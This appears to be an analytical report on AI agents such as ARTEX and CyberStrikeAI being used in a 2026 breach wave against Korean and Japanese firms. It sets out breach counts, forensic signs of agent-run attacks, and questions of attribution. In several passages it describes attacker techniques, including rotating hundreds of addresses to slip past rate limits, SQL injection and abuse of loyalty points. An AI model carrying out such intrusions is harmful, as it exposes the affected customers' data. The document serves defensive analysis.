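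### Which breaches are tied to ARTEX

The evidence that ARTEX was used is strongest for the Shinhan breach. On 6 October, the day before CrowdStrike published, Mimura reported traces of the tool on the infrastructure behind that attack, and the brokers' service appears among the systems in CrowdStrike's report. KB Kookmin is the next most likely case because its staff system matches the other description in the report, but the public evidence of a link to ARTEX is weaker.

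Hana's breach is harder to link to ARTEX. According to Edaily's *신한·국민 이어 하나도 뚫렸다…고객 89명, 주민번호 등 유출* (2026), the bank blamed an AI agent when it announced the breach on 2 October, five days before CrowdStrike's report. It is unclear how the bank knew this, and the agent may not have been ARTEX. Hana blocked an address seen in attacks on other institutions, and Mimura reported that related addresses had turned up at seven financial firms. Both suggest a common source, but a shared address links a victim to a server without identifying the program the attacker ran from it.

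The timing of the attacks on Yegaram, BNK Busan and Hyundai Capital fits the campaign, but it is unclear whether the attacker used ARTEX. Coker lists Yegaram among the campaign's reported victims and cites press coverage for the number of people affected. The evidence is weaker for the two churches, which were looking into attacks that may have involved AI tools.

Most of the 37 companies in the November count have no established link to the tool. CrowdStrike dated the campaign from late September to early October, while the FSC's count runs to 3 November. A breach reported in late October may have begun during the campaign, but CrowdStrike's report of 7 October cannot cover later attacks. The thefts from pooled accounts also differ from the data thefts at Shinhan and KB, and different people may have carried them out. Meyers told Bang that CrowdStrike was following at least six groups worldwide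 that used AI agents in their attacks, and was finding new ones every week.

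## The breaches at Japanese companies

### How far the numbers rose

The breaches at Japanese companies affected retail, transport, restaurants, insurance and cloud services, and no single count covers them all. In South Korea, one regulator counted the known victims, which were mostly financial companies. The most useful official count for Japan comes from its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Companies must report certain leaks of personal data to the commission, including suspected ones. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), published by the commission, gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access.

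| Month (2026) | Reports | More than 1 million people affected | Number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

Breach reports rose by about 40 percent between April and August, and then much faster. Companies filed about 10 a day in September and 52 a day in the first 16 days of October, according to *不正アクセスによる漏えい人数、半年余りでのべ2億6000万人に 日本人口の2倍超* (Umebayashi, 2026). Reports from those 16 days made up 40 percent of the total since April.

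The reports cover about 260 million people, more than twice the population of Japan. Umebayashi explains that this total includes suspected leaks and counts people once for every report they appear in. It may also change considerably, because in almost a quarter of October's reports the company did not yet know how many people were affected. The count leaves out government bodies and reports that go through other ministries, as many from finance and telecommunications do, so it may not include some of the best-known cases, such as Daiwa Securities.

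Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research company, has tracked leaks at listed companies and their subsidiaries since 2012. ScanNetSecurity reports that its preliminary count for January to October 2026 was 215 incidents, already more than the previous full-year record of 189, set in 2024. There were fewer than 20 incidents a month through September, then 109 in October.

The leaks were also much larger. Tokyo Shoko Research counted about 350 million exposed records, against 31 million in all of 2025. Ten incidents, six of them in October, involved at least 10 million records each, compared with three from 2012 through 2025. A few very large cases account for much of the total. ITmedia reported that an attack on the parcel carrier Sagawa in late September may have exposed up to 53.23 million records, which would be about 15 percent of the 350 million. The count also includes records that companies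 lost without being attacked.

The security company TrendAI counts cyber incidents more broadly. It recorded 86 in September, up about 18 percent from August and 37 percent from July, according to The Straits Times. This fits the gradual summer rise in the commission's figures, but there was little sign of a rise among listed companies before October.

### Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and Lawson

Daiwa Securities announced on 5 October that about 220,000 records might have leaked. Umebayashi (2026), in *大和証券、22万件情報漏えいか 顧客約11万人の口座番号も*, reports that the records included the names, email addresses and account numbers of about 110,000 customers. Others were inquiries that did not identify anyone.

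The attacker reached this data through Scala Communications, the supplier that handles inquiries from Daiwa's website. According to TV Asahi's *企業向け問い合わせ受付システムに不正アクセス 最大5社から71万件余の情報漏洩か* (2026), the intrusion lasted from the night of 2 October to the following morning. The attacker logged in to the administration site of Scala's inquiry system, i-ask, and installed a malicious program there (Mimura, 2026, *スカラコミュニケーションズの「i-ask」に不正アクセス、最大71万3,126件の個人情報漏洩の恐れ*). The program may have collected 713,126 records belonging to as many as five client companies on the same server. These companies included Citizen Watch and the insurer Sompo Japan, the latter with about 60,000 records (Mimura, 2026, *損保ジャパン、約6万件の顧客情報漏えいの可能性 大和証券・シチズン時計と同じ委託先に不正アクセス*).

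Daiwa announced the intrusion only two days after it ended, which is unusually quick. An attacker with a working password for an administration site doesn't need an AI agent to find a flaw in it, although an agent could have helped to guess or find the password.

The Straits Times names SoftBank Corp among the companies hit. The best-documented attack in the group was on its subsidiary IDC Frontier, which rents out computing capacity. On 7 October the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its cloud service and disrupted the region it runs from a data centre in Shirakawa, Fukushima prefecture (Umebayashi, 2026, *IDCFクラウドに不正アクセス 東日本の第1リージョンで障害*).

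Most of the known damage from this ransomware attack came from the loss of service. Sim and Teo report that 495 companies and local governments lost services. The frozen food distributor Nissui had to halt shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police went down. Sekayasa AI Blog's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), a compilation of breach notices, reports that the intruder also looked up information on 48 companies through the customer portal, but that IDC Frontier had found no sign that the data had left its systems.

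The breach at the convenience store chain Lawson involved Lawson ID, the account customers use to log in to its online services. Mimura's (2026) *【2026年最新】サイバー攻撃・情報漏洩の事例まとめ 事業停止・SaaS・認証・AI悪用から見る企業リスク* lists it among the cases of September and October. Its timing and target fit the wave of attacks but do not show which tool the attacker used. There is no known link between ARTEX and the breaches at Daiwa, IDC Frontier or Lawson.

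### Other large cases

Several consumer businesses lost far more records than these three. Sim and Teo list the software company Sourcenext (22.51 million customer records), the travel booking site Skyticket (14.64 million), Burger King (11.18 million) and the karaoke chain Big Echo (8.72 million). None of them has a known link to ARTEX. Companies often have to correct their first notices. On 16 October, for example, Skyticket's operator revised its earlier account and confirmed that card details and other data of up to 6,140 people had leaked.

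The table below adds cases with at least one known date. Most of the details come from Sekayasa AI Blog, which marks many of its entries as provisional.

| Company or service | What leaked or may have leaked | Dates (2026) | Known link to ARTEX | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDI, email platform for internet providers | Login details of about 12.2 million people | Intrusion on 16 May | None; earlier than the tool's release | Sekayasa AI Blog |
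| Aflac, life insurer | Contract data on about 4.4 million people | Intrusion 10–25 June | None; earlier than the tool's release | Sekayasa AI Blog |
| E-Store, platform for online shops | Data on about 23.4 million people | Intrusion 21 May–1 August | None; began before the tool's release | Sekayasa AI Blog |
| Times Car, car sharing | About 6.6 million accounts | Disclosed 29 September | None | Sekayasa AI Blog |
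| Seicomart, convenience store app | Data on up to 574,647 people | Disclosed 30 September | None | Sekayasa AI Blog |
| Sagawa, parcel carrier | Up to 53.2 million records | Attack in late September | None | ITmedia |
| Yamato, deferred payment service | Data on about 5.3 million users | Disclosed 2 October | None | Sekayasa AI Blog |
| infoQ, survey site that pays in points | Data on 894,082 members | Intrusion on 2 October | None | Sekayasa AI Blog |
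| Yakiniku King, restaurant chain | Data on about 10.8 million members | Disclosed 5 October | None | Sekayasa AI Blog |

The earliest intrusions, at KDDI and Aflac, came before ARTEX was released in July, so attackers were able to take millions of Japanese customers' data without it.

### What the targets had in common

Most of these companies lost data through a website or app where customers log in to book, buy, pay or collect points. According to ScanNetSecurity's summary, a National Cybersecurity Office paper of 26 October said that attacks on web systems had surged that month and spread beyond their usual targets, online shops. The attackers examined sites thoroughly for a way in, then searched the sites' databases for personal information and copied it fairly quickly.

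Such sites are attractive because they have to be open to the public and often hold years of customer records. Some also hold loyalty points or digital gifts, which can be spent or resold quickly, whereas a thief with names and addresses still has to find a buyer. At infoQ, the attacker took members' data and made 611 fraudulent exchanges of their points. (infoQ's operator, GMO Research & AI, belongs to the same group as GMO Ierae.) Digital gift companies are among the targets GMO Ierae found, but not among the victims named above.

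Mobile apps may have given attackers another way in. The National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対応特設サイト* (2026), a page of official notices about the attacks, links to a 13 October warning in which the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology named the analysis of apps as one cause of the leaks. A shop's app contains the instructions for requesting a customer's points or orders from the company's server. By studying a copy of the app, an attacker can learn where the server is and what requests it accepts, then look for requests that it fails to check. This method would suit attacks on convenience stores and restaurant chains, but the warning does not establish which companies lost data this way.

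Although the targets were similar, the attackers used different methods to get in. Specialists from three security firms tried to sort 81 incidents since July by method of entry, in an analysis published on 7 October and summarised by Inoue. Nine involved flaws in widely used software, four involved weak accounts or login checks, and three involved flaws peculiar to one website. The companies had disclosed too little about the other 65 to classify them.

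Older automatic scanners handle the largest of the classified groups well. AI agents have a clearer advantage with flaws peculiar to one site, but only three cases involved these. Sixteen incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may not be typical, since a company can describe a known software flaw more easily than a mistake in its own code. The authors thought that the probing of individual sites was becoming more visible in the logs they had seen.

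### How many breaches involved ARTEX

Between zero and eight of the disclosed Japanese breaches have a published link to ARTEX. GMO Ierae counted eight targeted companies that had announced leaks in September or October, but it did not say which servers were used against each one. Some or all of them may have been targeted only from the six servers on which the firm did not name ARTEX. Even if an attacker targeted a company from one of the servers, someone else may have taken the data.

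GMO Ierae listed the industries of the eight victims but did not name them. The industries are too broad to identify a victim from the news, because those such as online retail and insurance each include many companies that announced leaks in those weeks. 24matins' *GMO Internet appelle ses clients à la prudence après une intrusion* (2026) reports that there is no confirmed link between the tool and the case of GMO Ierae's own parent, GMO Internet Group.

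The privacy commission received 1,133 reports between 1 September and 16 October, so eight companies would be less than 1 percent of the total. The true share of attacks that used ARTEX could be much higher. GMO Ierae cautioned that its findings covered only what it could observe, and most victims' logs have never become public.

### Other reasons for the rise

A new reporting duty is unlikely to explain the rise in disclosures, because the commission's monthly figures use one definition of a reportable leak from April to October. Companies probably did look harder for breaches. The specialists whose work Inoue summarises published internet addresses for companies to search for in their logs, and advised them to check at least the past month. The commission warned about large leaks the same day. Two days later several ministries and agencies issued their own warnings, and the economy ministry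 also asked businesses for information about incidents.

A company that searched its logs that week might have found an intrusion it would otherwise have discovered months later, or never. The October figures run to the 16th, so they cover more than a week of such searches. Without daily totals, it is impossible to tell how much of the jump came before the warnings.

Shared suppliers also inflate the count. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. On 15 October, Naito Securities and the Daiwa Institute of Research, which runs Naito's online trading system, both announced the same intrusion, which affected up to 631 people (Mimura, 2026, *内藤証券のネット取引システムに不正アクセス、最大631名の個人情報漏えいの可能性*). The Scala intrusion could have led to six reports, one from Scala and five from its clients.

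A breach at a larger supplier can raise the count much more. Sim and Teo report that an intrusion at Arcadia, whose systems send emergency alerts, affected nearly 800 organisations, at least 111 of them municipalities. The commission's count excludes municipalities, but it would include reports from most private clients. If a third of the remaining organisations had filed reports, they would have made up more than a quarter of October's 830. It is unclear how many of them lost personal data, so this only illustrates how much one intrusion could raise the total. Duplicate reports are a weaker explanation for the six leaks of at least 10 million records that listed companies announced in October.

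Ransomware was already at a record high before ARTEX became public. Police received 123 reports of it in the first half of 2026, the most for any half-year since they began counting in 2020, according to *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先* (Akinai, 2026). In about half of the cases, the attackers got in through VPN devices, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside. The IDC Frontier attack may belong more to this older trend than to the autumn's data thefts.

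The count also includes breaches that were discovered late. Check Point's *Threat Intelligence News 2026 06 29* (2026) reports that KDDI detected the intrusion into its email platform on 17 June. Sekayasa AI Blog dates the intrusion to a month earlier. The blog dates the unauthorised access to Rakuten Drive, a file storage service, from 29 January to 17 September.

Digital Arts, a Japanese maker of web-filtering software, announced on 21 October that an intruder had used stolen operating credentials to enter its cloud systems and might have viewed customer information in six services. *デジタルアーツに不正アクセス、クラウド6サービスで顧客情報閲覧の可能性* (Mimura, 2026) reports that traces of the intrusion went back to July 2025. The company told all its customers to change their passwords but had not confirmed that anyone had taken data.

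The Digital Arts breach was announced in October 2026, in the same month and country as the ARTEX attacks, but the intrusion began a year before the tool's release. The attacker therefore cannot have used the published version to get in. The attacker may have returned later with newer tools, and the traces do not show continuous activity for 15 months. Even so, counting the breach as part of an AI-driven wave because of its announcement date would put its start more than a year too late.

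Several of October's cases were new, so late discovery does not fully explain the rise. The intrusions at Scala and infoQ both began on 2 October, and the attack on IDC Frontier came five days later. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, told Reuters that the rise suggested attackers had crossed a threshold in "effort, motivation and technical capability". The recent dates and the unusual size of the leaks suggest that attacks did increase around the start of October. The increase was probably smaller than the fivefold jump in daily reports, which also includes duplicates and intrusions that companies found only because they had started looking.

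## How investigators tell that an AI agent carried out an attack

In an AI-run attack, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps of a break-in, while a person sets the target and the goal and may step in now and then. This excludes two kinds of attack that people often describe as "using AI". If a person asks a language model for advice and then decides what to send to the target, the person is running the attack. If a program works through prewritten steps, it is a fixed script, even if a model wrote it, because no model makes decisions while it runs.

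For each request, a website's access log typically records the time, the sender's address, the page or function requested, a code for the site's response and the size of that response. It may also record the name of the software that sent the request, but the sender supplies that name and can make it up. The log does not record who or what made the decisions, so investigators have to infer this from the pattern of requests.

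| How the attacker works | What the site's log would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | The same requests in the same order at every site, often very fast, with no new approach after an unexpected reply |
| Person taking advice from a model | Fairly few requests, with pauses of minutes between ideas, and changes of approach that suit the site |
| Person running scripts | Bursts of fast, regular requests, with pauses while the person reads the results and picks the next script |
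| AI agent | Changes of approach that suit the site, often only seconds apart, for hours at a time |

Scripts and AI agents can be hard to tell apart in real logs. A script can contain some choices, such as trying a second page if the first is missing. An AI-run attack may also include stretches of purely scripted traffic, because an agent can call an ordinary scanner.

### Three analyses from the victims' side

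CrowdStrike had identified the attacker's servers in the Korean campaign by 7 October. Three analyses of the attacks in Japan, published between 7 and 14 October, had to rely on traffic and on records from the attacked companies.

The earliest, the three firms' study that Inoue summarised, appeared on the blog of Macnica, a Japanese technology distributor with its own security research centre. *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (Sejiyama, 2026) combined Macnica's findings with those of experts at Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and Secure Sky Technology. Sejiyama counted 62 announced leaks from Japanese web systems in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 119 in 2026 up to 6 October, 81 of them announced since July. Sejiyama counted a breach at a shared supplier as one case, which avoids some of the duplication in the privacy commission's figures, and left out ransomware and attacks that reused passwords stolen from other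 services.

The targets included a library catalogue, a seat-booking system for a sightseeing train and a university's reservation system for its seminar houses. Attackers used to favour online shops, where they could steal card numbers, but 11 of the 81 recent cases exposed little more than names and contact details, which are hard to turn into money. Sejiyama concluded that the attackers were probably trying any public site that held personal data and, when an attack worked, repeating it on other sites built with the same technology.

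The three firms had also handled some of the incidents and could read the logs. In these cases the attackers explored whole sites, using pages and functions normally while looking for any flaw that led to data. They looked for functions that returned more data than the page needed, and for members' features that worked without a login. In some cases they extracted access keys from a company's phone app and used them to make requests that looked legitimate. Such flaws differ from site to site and must be found separately on each one, and attackers had mostly preferred weak passwords and known flaws in common software. The firms found no sign that AI had discovered unknown flaws in common software. They base their case for AI on how extensively the attackers searched, since the individual break-ins were not especially difficult.

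According to Inoue's summary, the experts had no log or trace proving that AI was used. But they thought people could not realistically have done so much probing by hand, which made AI's involvement hard to deny.

The experts' argument is weaker if it counts only successful attacks. If a skilled person needs two working days to study and break into one site, the 81 leaks would represent 162 days of work, which three people could have done between the start of July and 6 October. The argument therefore depends on how many other sites the attackers probed without success. Companies rarely announce failed attacks, so outsiders cannot check that number from public notices, but firms that handle incidents may see many such attempts in their clients' logs.

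On 9 October, Cyber Security Cloud published a much more detailed analysis of a single attacker. The company began by searching traffic it had observed between 18 September and 8 October for two internet addresses that Macnica had published, though its data for the first eleven days was incomplete. In one attack, requests came from 326 addresses within about 40 minutes. The company attributed them to one attacker because the same identifier kept appearing in requests from different addresses. The strength of this link depends on the kind of identifier. A login session normally belongs to one user, while a value built into a tool could appear in the traffic of everyone who runs it.

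When SQL injection failed to get past the login, the attacker logged in with an account apparently prepared in advance and tried SQL injection again on the members' pages. When that also failed, the attacker turned to other users' loyalty points. The company did not see the attacker return to the same site on another day.

The methods also varied between sites. On some, the attacker used sqlmap, a public program that automatically tests for SQL injection. On others, the requests came from a general-purpose command-line program or from the networking functions of Dart, a programming language for phone apps. Some requests carried labels that imitated Windows browsers or Android phones. Cyber Security Cloud thought the variation might mean the attacker was choosing tools to suit each site.

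In a post on 14 October, GMO Ierae inferred from forensic logs that AI was probably involved. Such logs can record what an intruder did after getting in, so they usefully supplement records of traffic arriving at a website. On 19 October, the firm noted that the discovery of ARTEX on an attack server had confirmed its inference, but one correct inference does not show how often such inferences are wrong. An AI agent was also already an obvious suspect, because CrowdStrike had named ARTEX in the Korean attacks a week before GMO Ierae's first post.

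### Thirty requests a minute

Cyber Security Cloud saw several attacks of more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes, or roughly one request every two seconds. If 1,200 requests were spread evenly over 326 addresses, each address would account for fewer than four, about 11 minutes apart.

Many websites limit how often one address may send requests. If a site blocked any address that sent more than 20 in a minute, an attacker using one address at this pace would hit the limit within the first minute. Spread over 326 addresses, the 1,200 requests average fewer than four per address. That is less than an ordinary customer's browser, which may send dozens of requests to load a single page. A limit tied to the repeated identifier would have counted all 1,200 requests together, but the site's owner would first have had to notice the identifier.

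The figures are much better evidence that the attacker tried to avoid detection than that AI was involved. Some proxy services, which pass on traffic for their customers, rent out large pools of addresses and switch between them automatically, and any script can use such a service. The 326 addresses show that the attacker had access to such a pool or something similar, but they would look the same whether a person, a script or an agent sent the requests.

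Speed is slightly more informative. Cyber Security Cloud considered the volume of requests too high for a person working by hand. That is reasonable if most of the requests were separate attempts to find a flaw, but 30 a minute is unremarkable if the count includes images and other items that a browser loads automatically. An ordinary scanner can send hundreds of requests in a few seconds, and the company saw neither such bursts nor the regular timing of a script. A pace between a person's and a scanner's would fit an agent, which has to wait for its model's output before each new step. But an attacker can also slow a scanner down and vary its timing to make it less noticeable.

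The order of the steps is stronger evidence, because the attacker appeared to judge each reply before choosing the next move, at a pace that would be hard to keep up by hand. A prewritten script could try SQL injection and, if that failed, log in with a prepared account. It would be much harder to write one that recognises how a particular shop's points scheme works and finds a request that might move points between customers, because each site builds its scheme differently.

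Cyber Security Cloud therefore suspected an AI agent or something close to one, but stressed that it had inferred this from behaviour and had found no direct trace of AI. The behaviour would also fit fairly well with a skilled person reading the replies, choosing the next approach and leaving scripts to send the requests. The absence of bursts counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the scripts could have sent the requests slowly.

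A more exact test would measure the time between an unexpected reply and the first request that uses it. A person has to read the reply, think, and type or start another program. If the gap is repeatedly only a few seconds, through the night and at several sites at once, a person is unlikely to be directing the attack. Cyber Security Cloud did not see the same addresses attacking several sites at the same time, and took this as a sign that one attacker was behind the whole series. However, an attacker with a large pool of addresses could also have used different ones for each site.

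The wording of the requests may sometimes help too. The FBI has warned that an agent's traffic may contain words such as "authorized", which a victim could find in its own logs. Such wording is more specific to AI tools than speed is, but an attacker can remove it, and a human tester may write the same thing.

### Hard to deny, but not provable from outside

Other specialists took much the same view as the Macnica group. Kazuhiro Nakanishi of Akamai Technologies, a US company that delivers and protects websites, told ITmedia (*止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か*, 2026) that outsiders could not establish whether AI had played a part in any particular incident, but he thought it would be more unnatural to assume that the attackers were not using it.

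Nakanishi's reason was that the attackers in the recent cases appeared to piece together scraps of information and link several minor flaws to break in. Human attackers, he said, had tended to try one serious flaw on many targets. In his view, AI is far better than people at combining flaws, and it can write the code to exploit one in minutes, where a person might need days or weeks. He saw no reason for attackers not to use it.

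This is a sensible account of what attackers would want to do, but the evidence that they did it is thin. Nakanishi relied largely on official announcements, and for most of the 81 recent cases these gave too little detail to show even in general terms how the attackers got in. It is hard to tell from such announcements whether an attacker linked several small flaws or found one large one.

The experts' judgement that AI involvement is "hard to deny" is compatible with their warning about proof, because the judgement covers the wave as a whole and the warning applies to each incident. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 81 cases independently had a 10 percent chance of involving AI. The chance that none of them did would be about one in 5,000. An analyst could then be almost certain that AI had played a part somewhere, while thinking it unlikely in any given case. Real cases are not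 independent, since one attacker may be behind many of them, so the chance that none involved AI would be higher than this.

An attacker can also use AI without having an AI agent run the attack. Asking a chatbot to tidy up a script counts as using AI, and most attackers had probably done at least that by October 2026. The Macnica group similarly noted that AI had long been a normal part of cyberattacks. Its conclusion that "AI use is hard to deny" is a much weaker claim than saying that agents carried out the attacks.

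Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University who advises the city of Kobe on cyberattacks, said that AI was not the only cause of the leaks. INTERNET Watch's *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026) reports his view that AI is a threat, but hardly a major one for organisations that deal properly with their weaknesses. His argument is about why the attacks succeeded, so it could be right even if AI agents carried out all of them.

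### Files on an attack server

Unlike a victim's log, which covers one company, an attack server may hold the results from every target and the operator's instructions. The instructions are the most useful evidence for identifying an AI-run attack because they can show whether a person approved each step or only named a target and left the agent to work on its own.

Trend Micro examined three servers used against Japanese organisations. The servers held tools, lists of targets, results and histories of the commands that the operators had entered. These records let its researchers rate how large a part AI played in each case instead of guessing from network traffic. The Hacker News describes the findings in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

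One server ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that divided an attack among 44 agents. The files covered at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format and an index of evidence. The researchers identified these as "outputs of a structured process run by the platform", not notes an operator had made along the way. They classed the case as AI-driven, which is close to an AI-run attack.

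On another server they found a campaign that a person had led for 24 days in August and September, using a language model to help plan it and develop tools. By the definition above, this campaign was not an AI-run attack. In one intrusion, the attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default login and took land records, email data and Windows credentials.

AI played an even smaller part on the remaining server, where it had only helped write the operator's tools and scripts. The operator was experienced and had run an estimated six or more campaigns since January, mostly against VPN devices and other equipment at the edge of company networks. The finished scripts ran without AI, so a victim would have had almost no chance of detecting its use from their own logs. The researchers found no evidence that the three servers had the same operator.

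Server files also have gaps. Trend Micro's researchers could not establish which AI models the attackers had used. An installed tool does not by itself link a server to a break-in, so the Japan-led investigation's figure of about 1,000 suspect servers calls for caution, even though The Straits Times reports that most of them hosted AI tools such as ARTEX. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of these servers. A match between a server's records and a victim's is most convincing when each request lines up to the second. If the server's history shows an agent choosing a request and the victim's log shows it arriving a moment later, another explanation is very unlikely.

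Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of servers. CrowdStrike could read the Korean attacker's files because the attacker had left folders open to the internet, and the three servers that Trend Micro studied were exposed as well. Careful operators lock their servers or wipe them after use, so investigators cannot tell from exposed servers whether careful operators use AI more or less than careless ones.

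## What the shared tool shows about a shared attacker

The idea that one attacker was behind the campaigns in both countries comes mainly from GMO Ierae's post of 19 October, written by Fukumori, the head of the firm's cybercrime centre. It followed up a post from a few days earlier, in which the firm had inferred from logs that AI was involved.

GMO Ierae found ARTEX in use on the infrastructure behind intrusions at Japanese companies. The firm then worked with outside organisations to identify the server's targets. These were almost all in Japan and included about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which had sites in the same industry. Fukumori cautioned that this held only for what the firm could observe.

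He then compared the result with CrowdStrike's account of the Korean attacks and noticed that the attackers seemed to concentrate on one country and one type of business at a time, and to set up a separate attack server for each campaign. GMO Ierae used this pattern to search for more servers and found six, all using AI and aimed at Japanese companies.

| Attack server | AI tool | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
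| The server examined first | ARTEX | About 20 Japanese companies, nine in one unnamed industry |
| Further server 1 | Not named | Digital gifts, retail |
| Further server 2 | Not named | Education, gifts, printing |
| Further server 3 | Not named | Gifts in the form of points, marketing |
| Further server 4 | Not named | Insurance, finance |
| Further server 5 | Not named | Online retail, media, logistics |
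| Further server 6 | Not named | Online retail |

Eight of the Japanese companies GMO Ierae confirmed as targets had already announced leaks in September or October. The firm gave its information to law enforcement to help prevent further breaches. It was still checking whether the attackers had targeted countries other than Japan and South Korea.

Fukumori made a stronger claim about the Japanese breaches than about the link to South Korea. He wrote that the eight leaks showed a single attack group harming several companies. On South Korea, he inferred only that attackers were using the same method against Japanese companies. He came close to attributing the attacks in both countries to one operator when he remarked on a separate server for each campaign, but he did not mention an account, file or payment that connects them.

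Written out in steps, the argument from the shared tool to a shared attacker is as follows:

1. A server that attacked Japanese companies ran ARTEX.
2. That server and six others targeted particular Japanese companies.
3. Eight of the targeted companies had data leaks.
4. The attacker in South Korea also used ARTEX.
5. Therefore the two campaigns share a method, and perhaps an attacker.

### From a tool to a breach

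The most certain part of the argument is that ARTEX was on the server, because investigators can recognise a program when they find it. GMO Ierae did not discuss which version the server ran, but AhnLab found altered copies in circulation by mid-October. If servers in both countries ran copies with the same unusual alteration, that would link them much more closely than if both ran the standard release.

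The finding also covers only one server. Trend Micro examined another that ran the AI tool CyberStrikeAI, not ARTEX, against mostly Japanese targets. If the six further servers used a mixture of tools, ARTEX cannot connect them to each other, let alone to the attacks on South Korea.

GMO Ierae did not explain what it counted as a target. It might have counted any company whose name was on a list, whose website the server had scanned, or whose systems an agent had spent hours trying to get into. Many targets are not harmed, and Microsoft found that most of the targeting by the ARTEX group it studied had failed. It would also help to know about any targets outside Japan, since Fukumori described the server as aimed "almost" only at Japan. If they included a South Korean bank, that would connect the campaigns directly.

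The eight leaks are fairly good evidence that the targeting and the breaches are related. If, for illustration, each of the seven servers had 20 targets, and one in a hundred comparable Japanese companies announced a leak in those two months, one or two of the 140 targets would be expected to announce a leak by coincidence. Eight would be very unlikely.

Even so, someone else may have taken the data. A badly protected website can attract several attackers in the same month. Nishio, one of the security specialists ＠IT interviewed between 6 and 9 October, said that login details for almost all the victim companies had gone on sale shortly before the breaches. Anyone who bought working login details could have used them without ARTEX and without finding a flaw in the website. However, Nishio was speaking before GMO Ierae published its findings, so he was not referring specifically to these eight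 companies. The operator of the ARTEX server could also have been one of the buyers.

The eight announcements may also involve fewer than eight break-ins, because several companies may have used the same supplier. GMO Ierae had forensic logs from some of the intrusions and may have matched them with a server's records, but it did not describe a match for any of the eight.

### From a method to an attacker

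There is strong evidence that whoever operated the two servers CrowdStrike examined used ARTEX, but that evidence does not cover everyone who attacked South Korea's financial sector that autumn. In the argument above, "the attacker in South Korea" can therefore mean only the operator of those two servers.

That operator also used Claude Code alongside ARTEX, kept a file of Chinese instructions for it, and left folders open to the internet. Investigators could look for the same habits in Japan. A match on several of them would be much stronger evidence of a shared attacker than a match on ARTEX alone. GMO Ierae did not say whether the Japanese servers showed any of them.

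One visible difference between the campaigns is the number of IP addresses used. Coker reports that CrowdStrike linked all the Korean attacks it studied to a single address. According to Umebayashi, GMO Ierae's first post on the Japanese attacks described attackers switching between hundreds of addresses to avoid being blocked. This is only weak evidence against a single operator, because an attacker would have had good reason to start switching if the Korean banks had blocked its address.

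Fukumori's case for a link relies more on the choice of targets, but unrelated attackers could easily choose their targets in the same way. A thief who sells personal data might concentrate on one country because buyers may want records from a particular place. The Korean attacker asked specifically about marketplaces for Korean data. A thief might also concentrate on one industry because companies in the same business often buy their web systems from the same few suppliers, so a flaw in one site may also exist in others.

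The industries on the six further servers are hard to interpret. Gifts appear on three and online retail on two. One group might have divided the work roughly by industry, with some overlap. Alternatively, several groups might have chosen gift companies independently, because stolen gift codes and points are easy to spend or resell.

Investigators also can't tell from the separate servers alone whether the attacks came from one group or several. A group that sets up a new server for every campaign would leave several servers, each with its own targets, and several unrelated attackers with one server each would leave much the same evidence.

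GMO Ierae's search could also have made the pattern look stronger than it is. The firm started from the idea that the attackers focused on one country and looked for more servers on that basis. Such a search will tend to find servers aimed at Japan, whoever runs them, and to miss any that the same group used against many countries. The six discoveries show that more than one AI-using attack server targeted Japan, but they are not an independent test of the idea that led to them.

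AI agents also make attribution harder. Analysts have long recognised hackers partly by their habits, such as the order of their steps and the commands they prefer. When an agent runs the attack, many of those choices come from the model, so two unconnected attackers who use the same version of ARTEX with the same model against similar websites may leave similar traces.

Trend Micro's report *バイブハッキング* ("Vibe hacking", 2026) describes two campaigns against government bodies and financial institutions in Latin America, in which AI agents carried out the stages from first access to data theft. Both campaigns used AI agents in similar ways and set up tunnels to carry traffic between the attackers' control servers and the victims' machines, but Trend Micro attributed them to two separate groups. It took the similarity as a sign that techniques for misusing AI had spread widely among attackers.

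The attackers could also be separate people with some connection. Two members of a loose group might work separately and share tools. Two criminals might rent ready-made ARTEX servers from the same supplier, and those servers could look almost identical even though their users had never met. The shared method is well supported for the one Japanese server on which GMO Ierae identified ARTEX, but it fits all of these arrangements.

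### How much a shared tool is worth

The value of ARTEX as a clue depends on how many other attackers use it. A rule of probability known as Bayes' rule makes this precise. It starts with the odds that one attacker was responsible, before anyone considers the tool, and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding ARTEX if the attacker is the same ÷ chance of finding it if the attacker is different)

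Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds start at 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance that the Korean attacker also ran the Japanese server, and that this attacker would use ARTEX again 80 percent of the time. If only 2 percent of other attackers use the tool, the ratio is 80 ÷ 2, or 40, and multiplying the odds by it gives 10 to 1 in favour of one attacker. If 40 percent of other attackers use it, the ratio is only 2 and the odds become 1 to 2, so a different attacker is still more likely.

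| Share of other attackers using ARTEX | Ratio | New odds of one attacker | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The starting odds are open to dispute. The attacks happened close together in time, in neighbouring countries, and apparently for money, which might justify odds better than 1 to 4, but many criminals were stealing data that autumn. Starting odds of 1 to 20 would rise to only 2 to 1 if ARTEX were rare, and to 1 to 10 if it were common.

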